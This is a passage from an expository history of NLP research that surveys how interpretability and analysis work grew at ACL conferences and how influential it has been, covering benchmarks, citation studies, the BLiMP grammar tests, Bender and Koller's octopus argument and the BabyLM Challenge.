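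The models became more alike. Gururaja and colleagues calculated that 46.7% of the papers added to the ACL's online archive in 2021 cited BERT, though citing it doesn't mean that a paper used it. Only two other papers had ever exceeded 20% in a single year. The paper that introduced the transformer reached 27% in 2021, and the GloVe paper reached 21% in 2019.

This is good evidence that researchers designed fewer networks from scratch, but many of them went on to design tasks instead. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the most common answer (33%) was problem formulation and task design.

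The dominance of a few architectures may better explain why interpretability researchers studied existing models instead of building more readable ones. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) argue that people who work on interpretability, fairness or efficiency tend to choose a standard architecture because it limits how many things vary and makes the results relevant to more readers. Models that are readable by design, such as generalized additive models (which add up a separate contribution from each input feature), received less attention because nobody had shown they could match the best scores.

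### Cost, and the precedent of 2005

Many of the researchers in Gururaja's study felt that large systems were increasingly out of reach for universities. One feared that "we are building an upper class of AI" and that most researchers would have to build on models they could not reproduce. Participants from large technology companies also felt they had too little computing power. In the Metasurvey, 74% of respondents agreed that private firms had too much influence on the field, with agreement higher among academics (82%) than among people in industry (58%).

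These figures establish that people were worried, but neither study counted how many researchers gave up building models because of the cost, or what they did next. An earlier episode suggests that the cost of competing does not by itself turn people into analysts. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe a talk at an ACL workshop in 2005, which one of them attended. Franz Och of Google presented a translation system whose language model had learned from more than a trillion words, using over a thousand processor cores. Its accuracy rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the text:

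$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_2 N$$

Each doubling of the number of training words adds the same gain, so ten such gains require $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much text, which was more than any university could process at the time. Students in the audience lost hope for their unfinished dissertations, and professors expected to lose their grants.

Large commercial systems then led the rankings for translation into English until 2013, when a university group with modest hardware won convincingly. The group used KenLM, a program that greatly reduced the computing resources needed to run large language models. Meanwhile, academics had pooled their resources to write shared software, collected texts in languages that Google did not cover, and worked on better measures of translation quality. Many also tried to build syntax or meaning into their systems, but these methods did not last.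 Google Translate was still using a table of phrases when it switched to neural networks in 2016.

In this account, the researchers whom Google had outspent mostly kept building systems. They also had less to analyse than researchers later had with BERT, which was public and which nobody understood. Google's system was private, and a table of phrases with their probabilities can be easy to understand even when it is large. This difference probably matters more than the cost, although Saphra and colleagues do not make the comparison. They do name interpretability among the areas that become more relevant as models improve, but most of their advice to small groups concerns efficient algorithms, better evaluation and languages with little data.

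### Free models and shared software

According to participants in Gururaja's study, researchers used to write much of their own code, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers. Shared toolkits such as PyTorch and AllenNLP reduced this work, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes trained models and the code to run them, reduced it further. One participant said new students could now get started in a few weeks instead of six months. Saphra and colleagues note that many small university groups considered BERT inaccessible in 2018, but a few years later it ran on an ordinary laptop.

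Free access to trained models changed analysis considerably, since training a probe on an existing model takes little compute. Of the proposed causes, this one has the most direct link to the work researchers did, as the many studies of the same BERT weights show. But the same tools made it just as easy to fine-tune BERT on another dataset and report the score, so shared software can explain why analysis increased but not why researchers would choose it over building models.

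It also made understanding harder. One participant had stopped asking students to implement methods from scratch because the methods had become too complicated. Others had found errors in widely used tools, including an evaluation script that greatly inflated the scores on a well-known dataset. Some of the largest models were available only through a company's interface, without their weights, and most participants doubted that experiments on such models were scientifically valid.

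### What a leaderboard rewards

Senior researchers in the interviews remembered a time before benchmarks, when people judged a system by watching a demonstration. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s as the field outgrew this informal approach and DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began to tie its funding to regular measurement. Twenty years later, nearly all participants found benchmarks increasingly insufficient. Part-of-speech tagging had occupied researchers for about two decades, while models reached top scores on many newer benchmarks within a few years or even months. Some participants thought the pressure for high scores led people to look for modelling tricks instead of studying how models work.

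Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used ideas from economics to explain what is wrong with a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their test scores. They compared a model's utility, or benefit, to the people who use it with its value on the leaderboard. In simplified form, with $a$ for accuracy, $c$ for the cost of running the model and $r$ for its robustness:

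$$U_{\text{leaderboard}} = g(\text{rank}(a)), \qquad U_{\text{user}} = h(a, c, r, \dots)$$

In their example, a simple word-sequence model scores 78% on a task, an LSTM 81% and a model based on BERT 92%. A new model would rank second with either 82% or 91%, so the nine-point difference wouldn't affect its rank, although a user would notice it. A small, fast model with 85% accuracy might suit many users, but the ranking gives researchers no reason to build it. A model also keeps its rank if it breaks down when someone adds a misleading sentence, as the reading systems that Jia and Liang tested did.

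Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged that people built more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for instance, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. They recommended that leaderboards publish each model's size, speed and energy use, so that users could rank models by their own priorities.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make an argument about incentives and don't measure how many people had lost trust. The Metasurvey does, and its 88% is the strongest agreement on any statement about research priorities. But the qualities that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found neglected were mainly efficiency, fairness and robustness. Distrust of leaderboards therefore explains challenge sets and CheckList better than it explains probing or the study of attention heads. Nor did this distrust stop researchers from competing for higher scores. Participants in the interviews still regarded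 a better benchmark result as the only kind that reviewers accept without further justification.

### A role for linguists

The agreement test came from psycholinguistics, and many probing tasks came from linguistic theory, so people trained in these fields clearly contributed to the early studies. The surveys contain less evidence that their position in the field improved. In the Metasurvey, 50% of respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important practical problems, and 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw on specific results from linguistics or cognitive science. Both statements are about building systems, where linguists had been losing influence, rather than analysing them.

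Michael and colleagues wondered why there was so little interdisciplinary work if 82% of survey respondents wanted more of it. They suggested that the answers might be wishful thinking, because few people know how to get useful results from such work. One participant in Gururaja's study knew linguists who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

The choice of languages also suggests that linguistics had limited influence. Ruder's group examined the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021. Of the 18 in the interpretability and analysis track, 88.9% tested only on English, compared with 69.4% of all 461. At BlackboxNLP that year, nine of the ten papers they checked dealt only with interpretability and only with English. These samples are small, but they come from the part of the field where one would expect linguists to have the most influence.

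### Most papers still propose something

Ruder's group also recorded whether each of the 461 papers contributed to any of four goals beyond accuracy.

| Contribution | Share of ACL 2021 talks |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 17.8% |
| More than one language | 13.9% |
| Interpretability | 11.7% |
| Fairness and bias | 6.3% |
| None of these | 56.6% |

Ruder and colleagues use "square one" to mean the usual experiment, in which researchers train a standard model on English data and try to maximise its accuracy. They argue that researchers often move beyond square one, but usually in only one direction at a time. Just 6.1% of the papers contributed to more than one of the four goals.

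The 11.7% is only a rough estimate of the amount of analysis. It corresponds to about 54 papers, only 12 of them in the interpretability and analysis track. The classification counted only two thirds of that track's papers as contributions to interpretability, so it probably misses some analysis in other tracks too. Even if the true share were twice as high, more than three quarters of the papers would have had other aims.

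Data covering longer periods also show no decline in building. In *The Nature of NLP*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to find sentences in which a paper claims a contribution, such as a new method, dataset or finding about a task. They applied it to 28,937 ACL papers and found that contributions of methods and datasets have risen steadily since the 1990s. The average paper also contributes in more ways than before, so many researchers may have added analysis to papers that still propose a method. *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports that in every year since 2001, over 86% of NLP papers have mentioned at least one technical item, such as a method or dataset, that had not appeared before. This measure is very broad, because an analysis paper with a newly named test set would probably count.

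Recent studies of research topics indicate that the main change since 2022 has been a move to large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds about 445 papers on them at ACL 2025, after almost none before 2022, while neural machine translation peaked around 2019. These papers may analyse, train or apply the models, so the count doesn't show which kind of work grew most. *Drift Inspector* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing the claims in papers, finds that ACL has more work than COLING, another NLP conference, on efficient reasoning, multilingual models and the evaluation of models that handle both images and text.

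Researchers' aims are also more varied than building systems or understanding them. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from NLP and neighbouring fields such as linguistics and neuroscience. Only 16.2% considered developing intelligent systems a goal of their research. The others are not necessarily analysts, since many people build translation or search systems without thinking of them as intelligent.

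Counts based on ACL papers cover less of the field than they once did. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active NLP researchers published about 80% of their work at ACL venues between 2015 and 2020, but 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31% over the decade. If papers on new methods moved there faster than analysis papers did, ACL conferences would look more analytical even if no researchers had changed the kind of work they do.

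## A track at the main conferences, and how far the subfield reached, 2020 to 2026

The programme chairs of ACL 2020 created a track called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", and from then on authors could send analysis papers to reviewers who did the same kind of work. It was one of four new tracks that year, along with ethics, theory, and a special theme on the state of the field. Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) explain in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* that understanding how the best models behave "becomes critical" as the community pushes for higher performance. They justified the theory track by saying that earlier ACL conferences had little such work, but did not give this reason for interpretability.

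People connected with the BlackboxNLP workshop largely ran the new track. According to ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), Yoav Goldberg headed it. His seven area chairs, who oversaw the reviewing, included Belinkov and two of the workshop's three founders, Alishahi and Chrupała. Another area chair was Zachary Lipton, who had criticised the field for not defining interpretability.

Authors sent the track 164 papers, almost 5% of the conference's 3,429 submissions. Only 95 remained after the chairs moved 500 to 600 papers between tracks and removed those that were withdrawn or broke the rules. No other track shrank as much. Withdrawals and rule violations removed about 10% of submissions across the conference, so most of the missing papers probably went to other tracks. The chairs' only explanation was that many papers had been submitted to the wrong track. Some authors may have read "analysis"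 very broadly. Space may also have mattered, because the chairs planned for at most 15 papers per area chair, which would have given this track room for 105. The chairs found sorting papers so troublesome that they suggested abolishing tracks.

ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) shows that the track accepted 29 of 95 submissions in its first year, or 30.5%, compared with 22.7% for the whole conference. But the overall rate counts 341 withdrawn or rule-breaking papers that the statistics don't assign to any track, and without them it is 25.2%. At that rate the track would have accepted 24 papers, and the difference of about five could easily be chance. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that reviewers in the new track were unusually hard on this work.

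Newcomers could also learn the subject through tutorials at ACL and EMNLP, which chose their 2020 tutorials jointly with two other conferences. At ACL, Yonatan Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick taught a tutorial listed in *Notes from ACL 2020*, an attendee's record, as "Interpretability and Analysis in neural NLP". At EMNLP, Eric Wallace, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh taught "Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models". According to another attendee's notes, *EMNLP 2020*, they argued that test scores are not enough because developers also need to find faults in their models and errors in their data, and scientists may want to learn from the patterns a model has found.

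### How the track and the workshop grew

The track continued at later conferences. NAACL's *Paper Review Process* gives figures for 2021, and ACL (2023) published a breakdown by track in its proceedings.

| Conference | Submissions to the track | Accepted for the main conference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| NAACL 2021 | 110 | 28 | 25.5% |
| ACL 2023 | 209 | 53 | 25.4% |

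Submissions grew by 120% if counted from 95 to 209, but by only 27% if counted from the 164 papers originally submitted in 2020. The number of accepted papers rose by 83%, a figure that doesn't depend on which submission count is used.

The 2023 total consists of 189 papers submitted directly and 20 submitted through ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers before their authors choose a conference. The main conference accepted 35% of the Rolling Review papers and 24.3% of the direct submissions. ACL (2023) reported that Rolling Review papers tended to have a higher acceptance rate in many other tracks too. Among direct submissions, the interpretability track's rate was close to those for dialogue (24.5%) and information extraction (25.5%).

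By then ACL also had Findings, a separate volume for papers that the chairs don't select for the main conference but still want to publish. Xia, Li and Navigli (2021), in *ACL-IJCNLP 2021 Program Chair Report*, count 710 main-conference papers and 493 in Findings. In 2023 the interpretability track had 64 papers in Findings and 53 in the main conference, so counting only main-conference papers misses more than half of what the track published at ACL that year. Findings received 28% of the track's direct submissions, compared with 15% for dialogue and 16% for information extraction.

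At ACL 2021, the track had a session called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP 1", which Belinkov chaired. It opened with a paper on structural probes, the method that Hewitt and Manning had introduced two years earlier. A few years before the session, such a paper would probably have been presented at the workshop.

The workshop itself stayed about the same size. *BlackboxNLP*, its page in the ACL's online archive, lists these numbers of papers:

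| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 29 | 33 | 44 | 38 | 30 | 36 | 33 |

The first workshop, in 2018, had 33 full papers, so there has been no lasting growth in eight years. Interest could have grown without the workshop growing, because a one-day meeting has limited room and authors can now submit to the main conferences instead. The ninth meeting is planned for late October in Budapest, again with EMNLP (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

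Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP combined in 2020, and 160 in 2023. This 78% growth was the highest of any track that existed in both years. The 2023 figure is probably inflated, because the researchers counted all of EMNLP's "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" track as interpretability and analysis, although its name also covers papers that build language models. But ACL's own track grew by 83% over the same years without being combined with another, so the growth is real.

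Between 2020 and 2023 the two conferences published 477 papers in this area, about 7% of their total. It was the sixth largest of 27 areas, ahead of question answering and summarisation.

### Explainability as the theme of ACL 2026

Since 2020, ACL has often opened an extra track for a special theme, which in 2026 was "Explainability of NLP Models". The call for papers, ACL's *Main Conference*, argues that explanations help developers find errors and biases and make systems accountable, particularly in healthcare, finance and law. The 2020 chairs had justified their track by the need to understand strong models, whereas the 2026 call emphasized the people who have to rely on a model's decisions.

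The call repeated several of the subfield's unsolved problems, including how to measure an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had distinguished in 2020, and whether researchers can find "knobs" inside a model that control behaviour such as declining to answer a question. The ordinary interpretability track stayed open, and theme papers were supposed to focus on a model's internal workings. The boundary was not very clear, though, because the suggested topics also included using explanations to find mistakes in training data.

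The response was modest for a conference that had grown so much. According to ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the theme attracted 124 of about 12,150 submissions, or 1%. The chairs accepted 29 for the main conference, a rate of 23% compared with 19% overall, and another 27 for Findings. These papers were in addition to those in the ordinary track, so the 1% is a poor measure of the subfield's size in 2026. The theme also gave the subfield a more prominent place in the programme than a track does, with a panel discussion and a keynote by Tania Lombrozo, a cognitive scientist who studies explanation.

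### Who cites analysis papers

Some critics say that the track grew while its authors mostly read one another, and that analysis rarely gives model builders anything they can use. Mosbach and colleagues tested this criticism in a 2024 study, using citations, a survey and a close reading of several hundred abstracts.

"From Insights to Actions" (2024) builds a citation network from the 9,248 papers that ACL and EMNLP published between 2018 and 2023. It adds every paper that these cited or that cited them, using data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The full network has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The tracks of the ACL and EMNLP papers came from conference records, and a classifier predicted the tracks of the rest.

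To compare tracks, the researchers used the citation success index. If $a$ is a random paper from group $A$, $b$ is a random paper from group $B$ in the same year, and $c$ is the number of citations, then

$$\text{CSI}(A,B) = P(c_a > c_b)$$

A score above 50% favours group $A$. Suppose that three papers in $A$ have 2, 5 and 30 citations and three papers in $B$ have 1, 4 and 200. Group $B$ has a far higher average, but only because of one paper. The paper from $A$ has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%. The index mainly reflects how the ordinary papers compare, and the few famous ones have little effect on it.

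By this measure, interpretability and analysis did better than most tracks. A random paper from the track in 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only the tracks on ethics and large language models scored higher that year. The advantage is modest, and the 2023 papers had been out for only a few months to a year and a half when the study appeared, but the scores are evidence against the idea that nobody reads this work.

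In the full network, most citations to analysis papers appear to come from outside the subfield. This result depends on the classifier, whose overall F1 was only 0.61. On 556 papers that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 87.8% of the time. By their count, 506 of those papers were not about interpretability or analysis, so a program that never chose this label would have been right 91% of the time. The classifier found only 42% of the interpretability papers, although every paper it labelled as interpretability was one.

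Mosbach and colleagues consider the classifier's failure to catch some interpretability papers a conservative error, because it undercounts their own subfield. But the error favours them when they measure where citations come from, because a citation from a missed paper to another interpretability paper counts as coming from outside the subfield.

A repeat of the count covered only ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability and analysis papers, 846 (37.1%) came from the same track, so nearly two thirds did come from elsewhere. But the track published only about 7% of the papers, so its authors still cited one another much more than they would have if citations were spread evenly across papers. Authors in every subfield do this, and in the larger network the track was about average in this respect.

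In the set of papers with known tracks, 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models were to interpretability and analysis work, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

### Papers as bridges

Citation counts don't show whether a paper connects different areas. For this, Mosbach and colleagues used betweenness centrality. Imagine that a paper on summarisation cites a study of attention heads, which in turn cites a paper on translation. If there is no more direct link, the shortest chain from the summarisation paper to the translation paper runs through the study of attention heads. A paper's centrality is the share of such shortest chains that pass through it, averaged over all pairs of other papers:

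$$\text{BC}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest chains between papers $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number that pass through $v$. If two studies connect the summarisation and translation papers equally well, each gets half the credit for that pair.

The median interpretability and analysis paper since 2020 had a centrality of $1.23 \times 10^{-7}$, second only to the median paper on large language models, at $1.95 \times 10^{-7}$. These values are tiny because the network is so large, and several tracks had a median of zero. Centrality was only moderately correlated with the number of citations (0.33), so it adds some information beyond citation counts.

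The study's interpretation of high centrality as a sign of importance goes too far, because the measure doesn't account for why one paper cites another. An analysis of BERT can connect many areas simply because people in all of them used BERT and mentioned the analysis in their introductions. Semantic Scholar's labels support this explanation. It classified most citations to the influential analysis papers as background, while it most often classified citations to the leading papers from the rest of the field as citations for their methods.

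*Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025), which covers ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 1979 to 2024, also finds that language modelling had the broadest impact, both within research and outside it. Linguistic subjects such as phonology and pragmatics had relatively little. Analysis papers may therefore receive some of their attention because most of them are about language models.

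### What 138 people answered

The survey ran from March to June 2024. Of its 138 respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability or analysis. Even they typically used concepts from the subfield "sometimes" in their daily work, while those who did work on it typically used them "often".

| How the subfield influences respondents | Work on it | Don't work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
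| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine respondents said that interpretability and analysis research had no influence on their work, and 133 considered it important. Ninety percent valued it for understanding what models can and cannot do, and half mentioned making models more capable.

Most survey respondents agreed that NLP would have advanced more slowly over the previous five years without findings from interpretability and analysis, but they did not think progress would have been impossible. For work on bias, 72% called the subfield very important, and 63% did for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. For the engineering of large language models, 31% considered it unimportant, the highest share for any of the five areas in the survey.

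Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. They may know the work better, but Mosbach and colleagues also point out that the two groups probably have different papers in mind. Specialists read average papers as well as good ones, while outsiders hear mainly about the few that became famous, so both groups could be right about the papers they know.

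The sample limits what the high approval can show. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who find a subject unimportant are less likely to spend twelve minutes on a survey about it. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and there were only five full professors. Only one respondent was a practitioner who was not a researcher, so the survey provides almost no evidence about companies that use NLP. The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the overall approval, because enthusiasm among volunteers would not easily explain why specialists were less impressed than other respondents.

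One respondent objected that the survey questions did not require anyone to compare the research with anything else, and that research can have some benefit and still be a poor use of limited time and money. Others, including one who wrote "Without it, we're not doing science," rejected the idea of judging the subfield by its usefulness to the rest of NLP.

### What other researchers did with the findings

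Citations and opinions don't show whether a finding changed what anyone built, so Mosbach and colleagues collected 456 papers from other areas that Semantic Scholar marked as "highly influenced" by at least one of the ten most cited interpretability and analysis papers. They noted the themes in the titles and abstracts. More than a third of the 456 papers proposed a new method.

Researchers who designed better ways of prompting built on an analysis by Sewon Min and colleagues of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. Work on reducing social bias often started from two datasets that test models for stereotypes. These datasets fit the subfield's broad definition, but their influence is of a different kind, because a researcher can use them to measure bias without learning anything about how the model works inside.

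These examples show that analysis sometimes leads to new methods. They don't show how often, because the researchers selected papers that were highly influenced by the ten most cited studies. Also, a program assigned the label "highly influenced", and an abstract gives little evidence of where a method came from.

The evidence of influence was weaker among the field's most cited papers. The 50 most cited papers from other areas include the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, the language model BART and prefix-tuning, a way of adapting a model to a task without retraining all of it. Many cite analysis papers, but only 22 are highly influenced by at least one. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such work acknowledges findings from analysis but is probably not driven by them. Survey respondents likewise rated the subfield as less important for engineering large models than for the other four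 areas, although most still saw some use for it there. The study ends with a call for more "actionable" work.

The study measured the impact of papers from only two conferences, so its overall estimate could be wrong. It left out TACL, NAACL and the other regional conferences, and it used BlackboxNLP papers only as extra training data for the classifier. It also left out the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, where NLP researchers were publishing a growing share of their work, and the blogs and online forums where much of mechanistic interpretability first appeared. Including work from these places could raise the estimate if enough of it was influential, or lower it if much of it went unread outside the subfield. Survey respondents could name work from anywhere. Of the 29 papers that more than one of them listed as an influence, ten analysed representations, seven used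 probing and five were on mechanistic interpretability.

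## What the analyses meant for linguistics, 2018 to 2026

The citation study by Mosbach and colleagues measured influence on NLP, but many people who tested networks on grammar also hoped to influence linguistics. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, hold that the sentences children hear fit too many rules, so children must be born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Nobody had built such a preference into LSTMs or transformers, yet they learned to make verbs agree with distant subjects.

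In *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, Linzen and Baroni (2020) urged more linguists to join this work because linguists know which rare constructions to test. Rare constructions are often more informative about grammar than the common ones that mostly determine success in applications.

### A test suite for English grammar

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the test beyond agreement, with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the whole acceptable sentence than to the whole unacceptable one.

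Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences is slightly more lenient than the original agreement test, which compared only the two verb forms. Suppose that after "The cats" a model assigns *is* a probability of 0.06 and *are* 0.04, but assigns *numerous* a probability of 0.0001 after *is* and 0.002 after *are*. The model fails the original test because *is* is more probable than *are*, but it passes the whole-sentence test because *are numerous* has a probability of 0.00008 and *is numerous* only 0.000006. Warstadt and colleagues compared both scoring methods and found broadly similar results, with differences on some phenomena.

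The table shows accuracy for the LSTM from Gulordava's group, for GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 transformer language model) and for individual crowd workers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Phenomenon | Unacceptable example | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted herself. | 91.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 85.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
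| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 67.6% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 89.1% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Fillers and gaps | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 73.9% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Control and raising | There was unable to be a fish escaping. | 67.0% | 80.5% | 83.9% |
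| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 73.5% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative polarity | The truck has ever tipped over. | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 73.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys. | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Islands | Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All pairs | | 69.8% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

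GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement but much worse on islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. A model that used only five-word sequences scored 61.2% overall, so local word combinations cannot explain GPT-2's result.

Good average scores can hide failures. When a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 22 points. The models usually detected when a sentence with a question word lacked the gap it needed, but they failed on sentences like "Brett knew that many waiters find", which have a gap but no question word. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the models had probably not learned the general rule connecting question words (fillers) to gaps.

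They also retrained the LSTM on different amounts of text. Each doubling of the text added about 6 points on reflexives but only 0.4 on islands. At that rate, the model would need well over $10^{20}$ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. GPT-2 scored 70.6% on islands after an estimated 8 billion tokens, which suggests that this forecast doesn't apply to language models in general, although GPT-2 also has a different architecture.

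BLiMP soon became a standard test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included it in a general benchmark, and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) used it alongside similar test sets for Chinese and German. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objected that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences that are implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. This answers the objection about plausibility, but a lack of variety could still let a model do well on a few sentence patterns without having learned the rule.

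### From a network's success to a claim about people

Linzen and Baroni accept that such results can show that a built-in principle isn't necessary for a grammatical skill, if a network without that principle learns the skill in a way that matches people. They reject the further conclusion that data alone is enough. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so every learner needs some bias towards one rule over another.

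*On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2021) illustrates this with an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni. They trained networks on four examples: *aabaa* gives *b*, *bbabb* gives *a*, *aaaaa* gives *a* and *bbbbb* gives *b*. These examples fit both "take the middle letter" and "take the third letter". For the new string *aaabaaa*, the first rule gives *b* and the second gives *a*. Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly preferred the middle letter, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks preferred the third. Since all the networks were trained on the same data, the difference must have come from their architectures.

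McCoy, Frank and Linzen ran a similar test on English questions, the standard example in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. Their networks learned to turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" and then had to turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary and gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Some architectures favoured the correct rule, but changing the random starting weights could have a large effect. Only networks that received correct parse trees favoured the correct rule reliably.

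The amount of training text also limits the comparison with children. Linzen and Baroni cite an estimate that children hear at most 10 million words a year, while BERT learned from billions. They compare training such models to "reading entire libraries of books while sitting alone in a dark room". Children can see what people are talking about and respond to them.

Baroni proposed treating networks as linguistic theories. An untrained architecture would be a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and the same network trained on English would be a grammar of English that predicts which sentences speakers accept. He admitted that few linguists were interested. By May 2021, the agreement study by Linzen's group had 514 citations on Google Scholar. Baroni counted four from computational agriculture and only six from theoretical linguistics, three of which were opinion pieces.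 He also checked 37 recent theoretical papers from LingBuzz, a linguistics preprint archive, and found no references to deep learning.

He blamed this partly on the analysts, who changed models whenever engineers did. Of the 13 relevant papers at BlackboxNLP in 2018, 12 studied LSTMs. In 2020, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. A linguist who changed theories with so little justification would struggle to persuade anyone. Analysts also mostly tested whether networks had captured known facts, rather than using the networks to predict new ones, as a good theory does.

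Baroni's counterexample is his project with Yair Lakretz and others. They switched off individual units of an LSTM and found two that carried the subject's number to a distant verb. In "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", these units are still storing the number of *kid* when the network reaches *like*, so it has to rely on cruder cues there, and *toy* causes errors. This predicts more errors on *like* than on *is*, although *like* is closer to its subject. They found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people. The project is the clearest case here of an analysis leading to a new finding about human language, but it took about four years and covers one construction.

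### The octopus and the bear

The tests so far mostly concern grammatical form. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. By meaning they mean a relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. The intents concern things outside language, but a text corpus contains only the expressions.

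In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he learns to predict B's replies. Eventually he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He manages small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, he replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in similar exchanges. A supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because he doesn't know what *sticks* refers to.

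Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained only on the code of all the Java programs on GitHub. They argue that it could not be expected to execute a program, because the training data does not show what programs do.

The paper won an award at ACL 2020 and continued an argument that *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Bender and Koller had already collected objections from colleagues:

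- Enough text might be sufficient. They replied that people constantly form new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This is one of their weaker answers, because their octopus can also generalise across words that occur in similar contexts.
- Code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. They agreed that a learner could get some meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but counted this as information beyond form.
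- Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could fairly ask what performance on text would then count as evidence of understanding.

Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with the findings on agreement and parse trees, which they accept as knowledge of form. It doesn't directly apply to many current systems, because developers train them on images and people's ratings of answers as well as text, and Bender and Koller allowed that such additional information might teach a model some meaning. Good advice about the bear from a current chatbot would therefore not refute their argument.

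### As many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge addressed the problem that models see far more words than children do. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) described three tracks. Two restricted participants to prepared collections of 10 million or 100 million words, inspired by what children hear. According to an estimate cited by Linzen and Baroni, a child takes at least one year to hear 10 million words and at least ten years to hear 100 million. The third track limited only the amount of text and allowed other data, such as images. All models took the same tests of grammar and language understanding.

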